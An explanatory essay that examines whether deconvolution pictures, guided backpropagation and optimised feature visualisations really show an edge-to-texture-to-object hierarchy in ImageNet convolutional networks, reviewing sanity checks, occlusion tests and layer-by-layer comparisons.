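# Do visualisations show a real edge-to-texture-to-object hierarchy in vision networks?

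## What the edge-to-texture-to-object account claims

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. Researchers have published many pictures meant to show what the internal parts of such networks respond to. In these pictures, layers near the input seem to respond to edges, middle layers to textures such as fur or mesh, and layers near the output to whole objects such as dogs or keyboards. Many textbooks and courses treat this order as an explanation of how the network recognises a dog: it finds edges, combines them into larger pieces and eventually detects the whole animal. That explanation contains several claims, and separating them requires some background on how the networks work.

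### From pixels to class scores

A vision network receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained and visualised a network that took in 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and classified each image into one of 1000 classes.

Comparing pixel values directly is not a reliable way to tell whether two images show the same kind of object. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two Samoyeds in different poses and places can have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position, on similar backgrounds, can have very similar ones. A classifier has to ignore the large differences caused by pose and place and respond to the small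 ones that distinguish the dog from the wolf. Convolutional networks do this in stages, called layers.

The basic component of a layer is the filter, a small grid of numbers called weights. Take a 3 by 3 filter with −1 in each cell of the top row, 0 in the middle row and 1 in the bottom row. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds the nine products. If black is 0 and white is 1, a patch that is black except for a white bottom row gives 3. An all-white patch gives 0, because the top and bottom rows cancel. A patch that is black except for a white top row gives −3. The filter measures how closely a patch resembles a horizontal edge with dark above and light below. Oregon State University's *Deep Learning in Vision*, a course page for beginners, runs a filter like this over a handwritten zero, and the large positive results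 line up with the top edges of the pen stroke.

Sliding the filter across the whole image, called convolution, produces a new grid of results called a feature map. The network then replaces every negative number in the map with zero, and the resulting numbers are called activations. A filter and its map together form a unit, which papers also call a channel. A first layer has many units, each with its own filter. Zeiler and Fergus's first layer had 96. Each filter was 7 pixels square and covered all three colour grids, so it had 147 weights (7 × 7 × 3).

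The next layer does the same thing to the stack of maps that the first layer produced. Its filters span all the maps at once, so a unit there can respond to a combination, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one. At any one position the unit's activation is

a = max(0, b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the activations of the layer below that fall inside the filter's window, the wᵢ are the filter's weights, and b is a constant that the network also learns. The same formula serves at every depth.

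Between some layers, the network applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of a map (3 by 3 in Zeiler and Fergus's network). This shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object in the photograph. Pooling and stacking layers also enlarge the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect a unit's response at one position.

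After five convolutional layers, Zeiler and Fergus's network had 256 maps of 6 by 6 numbers, 9216 in all. Two fully connected layers follow. A unit there has no map. It takes in every number from the layer below and gives out a single number. A final step computes one score for each class as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which one can read as probabilities:

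pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sₖ is the score for class k and the sum runs over all the classes. For a photograph of a tabby cat that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave to ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same general type, the output was 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat, with the remainder spread over other classes.

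The network learns its filters during training. The usual training set is the part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people, that its organisers used for an annual competition. It has about 1.3 million training images in 1000 classes. The training program shows the network a batch of images (128 at a time in Zeiler and Fergus's case), measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and works out for each weight whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Zeiler and Fergus repeated this for 70 passes through the data, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. The labels name only the object, not features such as ears, edges or fur, so any division of labour between layers has to come from this training and the fixed layout of the network.

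### Texture, local shape and global shape

The tabby cat also helps define three terms. Texture is a repeating local surface pattern, such as the cat's striped fur, whose exact arrangement in the image does not matter. Local shape consists of the contours and small parts visible within a limited patch, such as the point of an ear, the rim of an eye or the curve of a paw. Global shape is the outline of the whole cat and the arrangement of its parts, with the head at one end of the body, the tail at the other and the legs underneath.

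Cutting the photograph into nine squares and shuffling them destroys the outline, but an ear or an eye that fell inside one square stays intact. Cutting it much more finely breaks up the ears and eyes too, but the fur is still recognisable. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use shuffles of this kind, with a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape.

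The cat example makes the boundary between texture and local shape look firmer than it is. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning roughly that measurements of the pattern are the same everywhere in the region. By this definition, a single bottle is not a texture, but a picture packed with bottles is, even though each bottle has a clear contour. Burgert and colleagues define texture by repetition and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of parts as shape. A network that recognised bottles by their necks, regardless of where the necks were in the image, could be described as relying on texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition and on local shape under Burgert and colleagues'. Some of the disagreement over what networks rely on may come from this difference in definitions.

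### The account in 2013 and 2017

Zeiler and Fergus made their pictures with a deconvnet, a method that sends one unit's activation back through the network to draw the part of a photograph that caused it. They applied it to a random selection of units and described the results layer by layer. Layer 2 responds to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 captures "similar textures", such as mesh patterns and text. Layer 4 is more specific to particular classes, with units for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 shows "entire objects with significant pose variation", such as keyboards and dogs. They took the sequence to show that the network's features are hierarchical.

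Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used a different network and a different method. The method starts with an image of random noise and optimises it until a chosen unit responds strongly. The network was InceptionV1, a 2014 Google classifier also called GoogLeNet. Its main part is a chain of nine modules, labelled from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. Each module is a group of convolutional layers working side by side. According to *Summit* (2019), which presents a later tool for visualising the same network, the correct ImageNet class is among InceptionV1's five highest-scoring classes 89.5% of the time.

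Google Research's announcement *Feature Visualization* (2017), published the same day, sorts the pictures under five headings: edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. According to the announcement, the network first detects edges, "then it uses those edges to detect textures", then uses the textures to detect patterns and the patterns to detect parts of objects.

The Google sentence goes further than the 2013 description, in which Zeiler and Fergus reported what units in each layer respond to. It adds that each stage is made out of the one before, which is a claim about the weights between layers, and a gallery of pictures does not show weights. The place of texture is also odd if we think of the process as assembly. Texture is by definition a pattern whose arrangement does not matter, whereas a face is an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. It is not obvious how one gets from texture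 to a face, and the five headings do not explain it.

The best-known review of the field, by LeCun and colleagues, doesn't include texture in the hierarchy. It describes a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects motifs (particular arrangements of edges), a third that "may assemble motifs" into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that "would detect objects as combinations of these parts". Teaching material tends to omit this cautious wording. The chapter *Learned Features* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* reproduces the InceptionV1 pictures and states without qualification that the last convolutional layers learn objects or parts of objects. Oregon State University's page was still teaching in 2026 that very deep layers pick up entire dogs and cats. Hadji and Wildes (2018) were more reserved in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional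 Networks?*. They wrote that "it is advocated" that layers progress from edges to parts to the entire object, and observed that empirical work on what the layers do had largely been limited to visualisations.

Geirhos and colleagues called the idea a "widely accepted intuition" and named it the shape hypothesis. They quoted the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who wrote in 2015 that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". In this form, the account describes both what units respond to and how the network reaches its answer, by combining edges into wheels and windows until a car is easy to classify.

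### Four questions that can have different answers

The account as people usually tell it answers yes to all of the following.

1. Do the pictures show what excites units on ordinary photographs?
2. Do units at each depth respond to the kind of thing shown?
3. Does the network compute later units from earlier ones in the way that one assembles parts into a whole?
4. Does the final classification depend on the object shapes seen in late layers?

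A visualisation can mislead even when the method that made it worked as intended. An optimised image might activate a unit more strongly than any photograph does, using a pattern that no photograph contains. The image would then correctly show what activates the unit most, but it would be a poor guide to what the unit does when the network processes photographs of cats.

Even if the picture is faithful, it shows only the strongest responses. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the top nine for each unit. A unit whose top nine photographs all contain dog faces might also respond, somewhat less strongly, to wheels or to fur without a face. Calling it a dog-face detector means generalising from only its nine strongest responses.

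In a plain stack of layers, a unit has access to the image only through the layer below, so the network always computes later units from earlier ones. The account's claim about assembly is stronger. It implies that a unit for dog heads should have large positive weights from units for eyes, snouts and ears, and should respond more when these are in roughly the right places. A unit could instead add up evidence of fur and noses from anywhere in its receptive field. Photographs that contain both dog fur and a dog's nose nearly always contain a dog, so the photographs that excite this unit most would also show dogs, and its pictures could look much the same as those of a unit that responds to the arrangement.

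What the final classification depends on is a further matter, and a toy example shows why. Imagine a network with two classes, cat and elephant. Early units detect edges. Middle units include one for striped fur and one for wrinkled grey skin, along with units for ears, trunks and paws. The last layer has a unit for whole cats and another for whole elephants, each built from part units in the right arrangement. Every picture of every unit is accurate. But the network also has a direct connection from the middle layer to the class scores, and training has settled on these weights:

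cat score = 5 × fur + 0.1 × whole cat

elephant score = 5 × skin + 0.1 × whole elephant

Suppose each unit outputs 1 when its object or pattern is present and 0 otherwise. An ordinary photograph of a cat then scores 5.1 for cat and 0 for elephant, so the network classifies it correctly. Geirhos and colleagues made images of a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. For such an image, the whole-cat unit still correctly outputs 1, but the cat score is only 0.1 and the elephant score is 5, so the network classifies it as an elephant. Deleting the whole-cat unit would lower the ordinary photograph's cat score from 5.1 to 5.0 without changing its classification. The direct connection is used for simplicity, since a few extra units in the last layer that copied the fur and skin activations forward would have the same effect.

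This network fits the account on the first three questions but not on the fourth. The example is no evidence that training ever produces such networks, but it does rule out the common inference that a network with a whole-cat unit in a late layer must recognise cats by their shape. Burgert and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, also distinguish the presence of shape features in deeper layers from their use in classification. Accurate pictures of the whole-cat unit, and a complete account of how earlier units feed into it, would not reveal the weight of 0.1. That requires looking at the weights that lead into the class scores, or altering the image or the network and measuring how the scores change.

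## How deconvolution pictures are made and what they show

A first-layer filter acts directly on pixels, so printing its weights as a small colour image shows an edge or a blob of colour, but a filter in layer 4 acts on a stack of maps from layer 3, and printing its weights shows nothing recognisable. Zeiler and Fergus visualised these deeper filters with the deconvnet, which runs a trained network's operations in reverse, from one activation down to the pixels.

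### From one activation back to pixels

The network first processes a photograph in an ordinary forward pass. At every max-pooling step, the program records which position in each small neighbourhood held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The user then chooses one activation, for example the largest number in the map of a layer 4 unit, and the program sets every other activation in that layer to zero. The deconvnet then unpools, rectifies and filters, repeating these operations layer by layer down the network.

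Unpooling reverses max pooling. If a neighbourhood held the values 1, 7, 2 and 4, max pooling passed only the 7 to the next layer, without its position. The deconvnet looks up that position in the switches, then writes the backward signal there and zeros in the other three places.

Rectifying sets negative values to zero, as the network does in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed activations to be non-negative too.

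Filtering uses transposed versions of the network's own filters. In the forward direction, a filter turns a patch into one number. In the backward direction, the deconvnet turns one number into a patch: it multiplies the whole filter by that number and adds the result to the layer below. For the 3 by 3 filter that detects a horizontal edge, a backward signal of 3 produces a patch with −3 along the top and 3 along the bottom, which is a picture of the edge itself. Neighbouring patches overlap, and their values add up. (Programs get the same result by sliding a copy of the filter that they have flipped vertically and horizontally.)

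The deconvnet now has an approximate version of the layer below and repeats the same steps from there. At the input layer, it produces three numbers for every pixel, which can be displayed as an image. Only pixels inside the unit's receptive field can differ from zero, so pictures from deeper layers cover larger regions.

### Three rules for the rectifier

Most of the later argument about deconvnets concerns the rectifying step. At about the same time, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed a closely related picture based on the gradient of a class score, which gives, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Computing the gradient also means running the network backwards through the same switches and transposed filters, but the rule at the rectifying step is different. A year later, *Striving for Simplicity*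 (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules and named the result guided backpropagation.

Suppose three units received the inputs 2, −1 and 3 in the forward pass, and the signals coming back to them from the layer above are −1, 4 and 5.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Plain gradient passes on | −1 | 0 | 5 |
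| Deconvnet passes on | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The plain gradient blocks unit B because that unit's forward input was negative. The unit was off, so a tiny change to its input would not have affected anything above it. The deconvnet uses only the sign of the signal coming back, which is negative at unit A, so it blocks that unit instead. Guided backpropagation applies both rules and therefore blocks both units.

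The deconvnet can therefore draw a pattern through unit B, although unit B contributed nothing to the response to this photograph. It also leaves out unit A, which was active and lowered the chosen activation, so the picture contains no evidence against what it seems to show. However, deconvnet pictures are easier to read than plain gradients, which look like scattered noise. They have recognisable contours, and guided backpropagation produces even sharper ones.

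### What the photograph contributes

The filters are the same for every photograph, but the switches come from one particular photograph. For this reason Springenberg and colleagues describe a deconvnet picture as conditioned on an image and not as a direct view of what the network has learned. They had a good test case, a 12-layer ImageNet classifier with no max pooling and hence no switches. For its first three layers they could draw each unit's pattern without using any photograph. In higher layers the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure. Their explanation is that a high-layer unit responds to many different versions of its pattern, so there is no single image to recover. (Incidentally, the usual edge filters appeared only in the third layer of this network, not in the first.)

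So pictures of deeper layers depend more on the photograph. The weights alone can produce the early edges, but the dogs and keyboards of layer 5 are recognisable partly because the switches were recorded from photographs of dogs and keyboards.

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tried to find out how large that share is. They passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet, the 2012 network on which Zeiler and Fergus had based theirs, and kept the information recorded in the forward pass fixed. They then made pictures starting from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, particularly in the deeper layers, which suggests that they show little that is specific to the chosen unit.

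Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked whether the pictures single out the main object, using 4276 photographs in which people had outlined it. They generated each picture from the highest class score, converted it into an estimated outline, and measured its overlap with the human one (the shared area divided by the area that either covers). Deconvnet pictures from AlexNet reached 48%, compared with 46% for the same blurry blob used for every photograph and 57% for plain gradients. The contours in a deconvnet picture made from the top of the network evidently come from all over the photograph. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's modified network, and their deconvnet pictures looked less sharp than the originals.

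The way Zeiler and Fergus chose photographs matters as much as the algorithm. For each unit, they searched the ImageNet validation set, which the network had not seen in training, for the nine strongest activations, and drew each one separately to show more variety than a single picture would. But as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, such a photograph characterises the unit before the deconvnet is applied. If all nine photographs contain dog faces, the drawings will look alike partly because they all use switches recorded from dog faces.

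### Tests with random weights and changed classes

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave a mathematical reason for these results. They argued that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation mostly recover parts of the input image, regardless of the chosen class.

Their argument starts from a small network with random weights, which has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer, a rectifier and a weighted sum that produces the class scores. Guided backpropagation paints a filter into a patch only if the filter responded positively to that patch and has a positive weight into the chosen score. Take a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0), and let the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) stand in for a large random set. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively. Their sum is (2, 0), which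 is the patch itself at twice the strength. For a large number of random filters w and a patch y, the average contribution is

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 if the filter responds positively and 0 otherwise, c is the standard deviation of the random weights and ‖y‖ is the length of y as a vector. The right-hand side points in the direction of the patch, and the class does not appear in it. Choosing another class changes which filters have positive weights into the score, but any large random selection averages out to the same patch.

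The deconvnet includes filters whether or not they responded positively. In the toy example, all four filters then count and sum to (0, 0), so the deconvnet should give only noise in a random network without pooling. Max pooling passes on the largest value in each neighbourhood, which is usually positive, and the switches later send the backward signal only to those positions. This imperfectly restores the selection of positively responding filters that produced the image under guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfection may explain the odd texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures, which is a reason for caution when a middle-layer picture seems to show a texture. Plain gradients also give noise in a random network, but they do so because they keep negative weights as well as positive ones, and the copies of the patch cancel.

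The experiments mostly came out as predicted. With a photograph of a tabby cat and a random network of 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the deconvnet produced one too. In a network where every hidden unit received every pixel, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse image than 64 small filters. Small filters help because the averaging needs few random filters when each patch has few pixels. Both methods reproduced the cat in fine detail in VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier from 2014, when all its weights were random.

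Nie and colleagues then used the trained VGG-16 to make pictures for a randomly chosen class instead of the cat. The plain gradient changed greatly, but the other two pictures barely changed. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the pictures for two random classes was much larger for plain gradients than for either of the other methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The deconvnet picture was almost unchanged and still showed the panda.

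Their summary, that the two methods do "nothing but (partial) image recovery", is too strong for trained networks. In their own results, random weights reproduced the whole photograph, but trained weights removed much of the background. When they loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the rest random, guided backpropagation removed more of the image with each additional trained convolutional layer. Using trained weights in the fully connected layers made almost no further difference. The pictures would be more accurately described as the photograph seen through a filter that the convolutional layers have learned and that depends very little on the class in question.

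### Later checks and objections

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned the random-weight test into a general procedure. They took Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, and replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 stages from the top down. They reported that guided backpropagation showed no change at any stage. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The pictures changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant, even though the network had memorised arbitrary answers. They noticed that the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, looks strikingly similar to guided backpropagation.

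Part of the 17-stage result is wrong. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided-backpropagation pictures identical even when the early layers were random. After the bug was fixed, the pictures were still insensitive to the later layers. Sixt and colleagues also tested the deconvnet, which Adebayo and colleagues had not. They fed two unrelated sets of random numbers into the top of a trained network and sent both down by the deconvnet rule. Lower in the network, the two signals had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical apart from scale. They found the same for guided backpropagation.

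They also observe that these methods bring out the contours of objects, yet Geirhos and colleagues had found that a network may classify a cat-shaped image with elephant skin as an elephant. Anyone judging from the pictures would expect the network to classify the image by its shape.

Two papers dispute the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. Most ImageNet photographs and digit images have one object in the middle, so a random network and a trained one could both highlight it, and the similarity would be little evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld built composite images from two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random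 one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score on the random-weight test, since one sample of noise never resembles another. The test therefore favours noisy methods like the plain gradient. They also argued that randomising the top layers preserves the strong activations in the layers below, so a faithful picture should stay partly the same. When they blurred the regions each method marked as important, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the network's output much better than plain gradients did.

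These are good objections, and they make it hard to dismiss guided backpropagation as a mere edge detector. They give less support to the deconvnet, which neither paper tested. The random-weight tests are also only partly relevant to a picture of a layer 4 unit, because the layers above layer 4 play no part in making it. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment, in which they swapped units, is more relevant, and neither objection affects it.

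Recent literature has not settled the matter. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes both methods as sharp but unable to pick out a requested class when a photograph contains several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts the random-weight result among the strongest empirical criticisms of guided backpropagation but adds no experiment. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares how well image patches can be recovered from the activations of trained and random layers, and reports that the gap differs from model to model. This suggests that the balance between learning and architecture in VGG-16 may not hold for other networks, although the study did not examine deconvnet pictures.

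### The occlusion test

Zeiler and Fergus had anticipated some of the doubts. They slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network at each position, recording the probability of the correct class and the total activation in one layer 5 map, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the deconvnet picture of this map showed the dog's face. Covering the face sharply lowered the map's activation, and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell too. When the face was covered but a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the picture shows the structure that stimulates the map, and they took this to validate their other pictures.

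The test is valuable because it involves no backward pass, so Nie and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to it. It confirms that the deconvnet drew the right part of the photograph, but not that it drew the right things within that part. The grey square hides the outline of the face, the eyes and the fur all at once, so the activity would fall whichever of them the unit needed. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the square's colour also affects the result. They recommend random pixel values as an alternative, since a uniform square adds new edges to the image. Zeiler and Fergus also show only three photographs, which is weak evidence for a whole gallery.

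In a second experiment, they used smaller covers. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part in each (say, the left eye) and measured how consistently the layer 5 activations changed from dog to dog. On their scale, where lower means more consistent, covering an eye gave about 0.07, covering the nose 0.08 and covering random parts 0.11. So layer 5 seems to contain something that corresponds to eyes and noses across different dogs. In layer 7 the difference had nearly gone, with 0.07 for eyes, noses and random parts.

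The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet. Pictures of its first two layers showed that the filters missed middle-sized patterns and that moving them four pixels at a time caused artefacts. They shrank the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from four pixels to two, and the network classified better. This is good evidence that the pictures are reliable near the input, where the photograph contributes least to them.

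### Grass, text and a wheel

Some of Zeiler and Fergus's examples do not fit the summary that layer 5 shows entire objects. The nine photographs for one layer 5 unit appear to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures show that the unit responds to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it. The deconvnet is especially useful here, since someone looking only at the photographs could easily have missed the grass. Grass is a texture by the usual definitions, yet this unit is in the last convolutional layer. Detecting grass may help the network classify animals that people tend to photograph on lawns, though the pictures cannot show whether it does. An occlusion test would be useful, but this unit is not one of the three that Zeiler and Fergus tested.

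In the other two of the three photographs in the occlusion test, the most active layer 5 unit was a poor guide to what mattered for the classification, even though the deconvnet had drawn that unit's preferred region correctly. One photograph shows a car with writing on it. The most active unit responds to the text, but the probability of the correct class drops most when the grey square covers the wheel. The other shows people and a dog. Its most active unit responds to the faces, while the classification depends on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many maps, not just the most active one.

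## How optimised images are made and whether they show normal processing

A deconvnet picture shows a recognisable dog partly because it starts from a photograph of a dog. Feature visualisation, the method behind the InceptionV1 gallery, starts from random noise instead, so any dog that appears must come from the network or from the constraints researchers put on the image. It is hard to tell how much comes from each.

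### The objective and the loop

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem as

x* = argmaxₓ [ L(x) − λR(x) ]

where x is an image, L(x) is the response that the user wants to increase, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural (the regulariser), and λ sets how much the penalty counts. When the target is a convolutional unit, L is usually the average of its map.

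A program solves this by gradient ascent. It passes the current image through the network, works out whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower L − λR, and changes all the pixels a little to raise it. Then it repeats the process with the new image. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights, which stay fixed here. Olah and colleagues took 2560 steps for each image in their 2017 article.

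A simple example is the horizontal-edge filter, with −1 in its top row, 0 in the middle and 1 at the bottom. The gradient at each pixel is the filter's weight there, so every step darkens the top row and lightens the bottom one. The image ends up with a black top row and a white bottom row, which give the highest possible activation, 3. The middle row keeps its random starting values because they don't affect the activation.

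Now let R be the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For any positive λ up to 1, the best image still has a black top and a white bottom, but its middle row is an even grey. With λ = 2, the best image has only half the contrast and the activation drops to 1.5. So the filter produces the dark and light rows, and the penalty alone produces the smooth transition between them. The two contributions are harder to separate in a picture of a dog's face from a late layer.

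To picture a whole class, the program can maximise either the class score or the probability that softmax computes from it. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from the score. They mention the standard explanation, which is that a class's probability also rises when the other scores fall, so an image can reach a high probability without containing much evidence for that class.

### DeepDream

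Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced DeepDream in *Inceptionism*. It usually starts from a photograph. The user chooses a layer but no particular unit, and the program strengthens whatever that layer already responds to. Its objective is the sum of the squares of the layer's activations, so strong responses count for more. If one activation is 3 and another is 1, raising the first by a small amount ε adds about 6ε to the objective, while raising the second by ε adds only about 2ε.

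This produces a feedback loop. Suppose part of a cloud activates a unit for birds slightly more than it activates other units. The first step makes the cloud look a little more like a bird, so the unit responds more strongly, and after many steps a detailed bird appears in the sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that amplifying low layers adds strokes and simple ornaments to a photograph, while amplifying higher layers adds complex features or even whole objects.

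The same photograph acquires ornaments or animals depending on the layer, which is consistent with the hierarchy. The animals show that the weights up to a high layer contain enough information to draw something like an animal. But the loop is designed to exaggerate. The bird began as a faint response to a cloud, and the finished picture doesn't show how faint that response was or whether it affected the classification. The choice of objects also depends on the training data and the photograph. The network in the cloud example produced animals because it had trained mostly on pictures of them, and horizons tended to fill with towers, while leaves tended to fill with birds and insects.

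### From noise to realistic images

If λ is zero, gradient ascent from noise finds images that activate the unit strongly, but to a person they are mostly noise and meaningless fine patterns. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. They attribute the patterns partly to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which leave a checkerboard in the gradient. With long enough optimisation, some of what the unit detects in photographs tends to appear too, but the images are still mostly noise.

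A high activation does not by itself produce a picture of an object. When Mordvintsev and colleagues tried to turn noise into a banana, maximising the activation alone did not work very well, but it did once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) likewise introduced several regularisers together because earlier optimised images had been less recognisable.

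The simplest regularisers suppress fine detail by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image slightly at every step. This removes the noise, but also weakens real edges and, presumably, any fine texture the unit prefers. A filter that blurs within regions but not across strong edges reduces the damage somewhat. With such a filter, the image for a unit that responds to both the weave of a basket and its rim could show mainly the rim.

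With random shifts, the program moves, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after the change survive. This removes noise that depends on exact pixel positions. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The constraint is easy to defend because a unit that is useful for recognising dogs has to respond to a dog even when its position in the image changes slightly.

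Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of such patterns, from broad gradations of light to very fine stripes, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into them. The program scales the waves so that the fine ones change more slowly. The same images maximise the objective as before, but the program takes a different path and may arrive at a different one of them. Olah and colleagues found the results much better, but could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

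The strongest constraint is a learned image generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. The program searches only among images that the generator can make. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. Suppose that a late unit responds to dog fur wherever it occurs. A generator trained on photographs tends to add a whole dog, because fur rarely appears in photographs without one. The unit would then look like a dog detector. Depending on the regulariser, the picture for the same unit can therefore look like noise, a patch of fur or a dog.

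### MACO and newer methods

The 2017 recipe was tuned on InceptionV1, and Fel and colleagues report that it fails on large modern networks no matter how many random transformations one adds. They examined images made this way for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Averaged over all 1000 ImageNet classes, these images had far more of their energy in fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

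Their remedy, MACO, splits each wave into its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its light and dark bands fall). It fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

x* = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ*))

Here F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, r contains the fixed magnitudes, and φ* contains the phases that maximise the average response over random crops and added noise. There is no penalty, so there is no λ. The choice to fix the magnitudes and optimise only the phases is based on experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude.

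MACO's pictures are closer to photographs on all three measures that Fel and colleagues used. One measure is whether other classifiers assign the intended class to a picture. Among pictures made from a version of ResNet, VGG-16 assigned the intended class to 90% of MACO's and 20% of the older method's. However, the network does not respond most strongly to the most natural picture. When the random crops and noise were removed from MACO on a vision transformer, the class score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the pictures became less natural. Fel and colleagues also concede that realistic pictures are not necessarily good explanations, and that a picture may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal that a network relies on a spurious cue.

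*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) again argues for MACO and still orders the methods by how strongly they regularise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) optimises the waves' magnitudes as well as their phases, and claims that this inherently suppresses fine noise. Fel and colleagues' measurements on transformers make it doubtful that this holds in general.

### Class images and photographs compared layer by layer

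None of these improvements shows that a network processes an optimised image the way it processes a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. (They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations at will while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.) The test uses the last layer, where each unit corresponds to one class, so its role is known. They made visualisations of these units by the 2017 method, fed them back into the network and recorded the activations in every layer.

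If a visualisation of "cat" shows what cats look like to the network, it should activate roughly the same units on the way up as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most and the same units least. They then put the result for each layer on a scale:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

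Here r_vis is the correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the correlation between different photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. As an invented example, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph have a correlation of 0.3. A cat visualisation that has a correlation of 0.4 with cat photographs then scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

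The score, averaged over classes, stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

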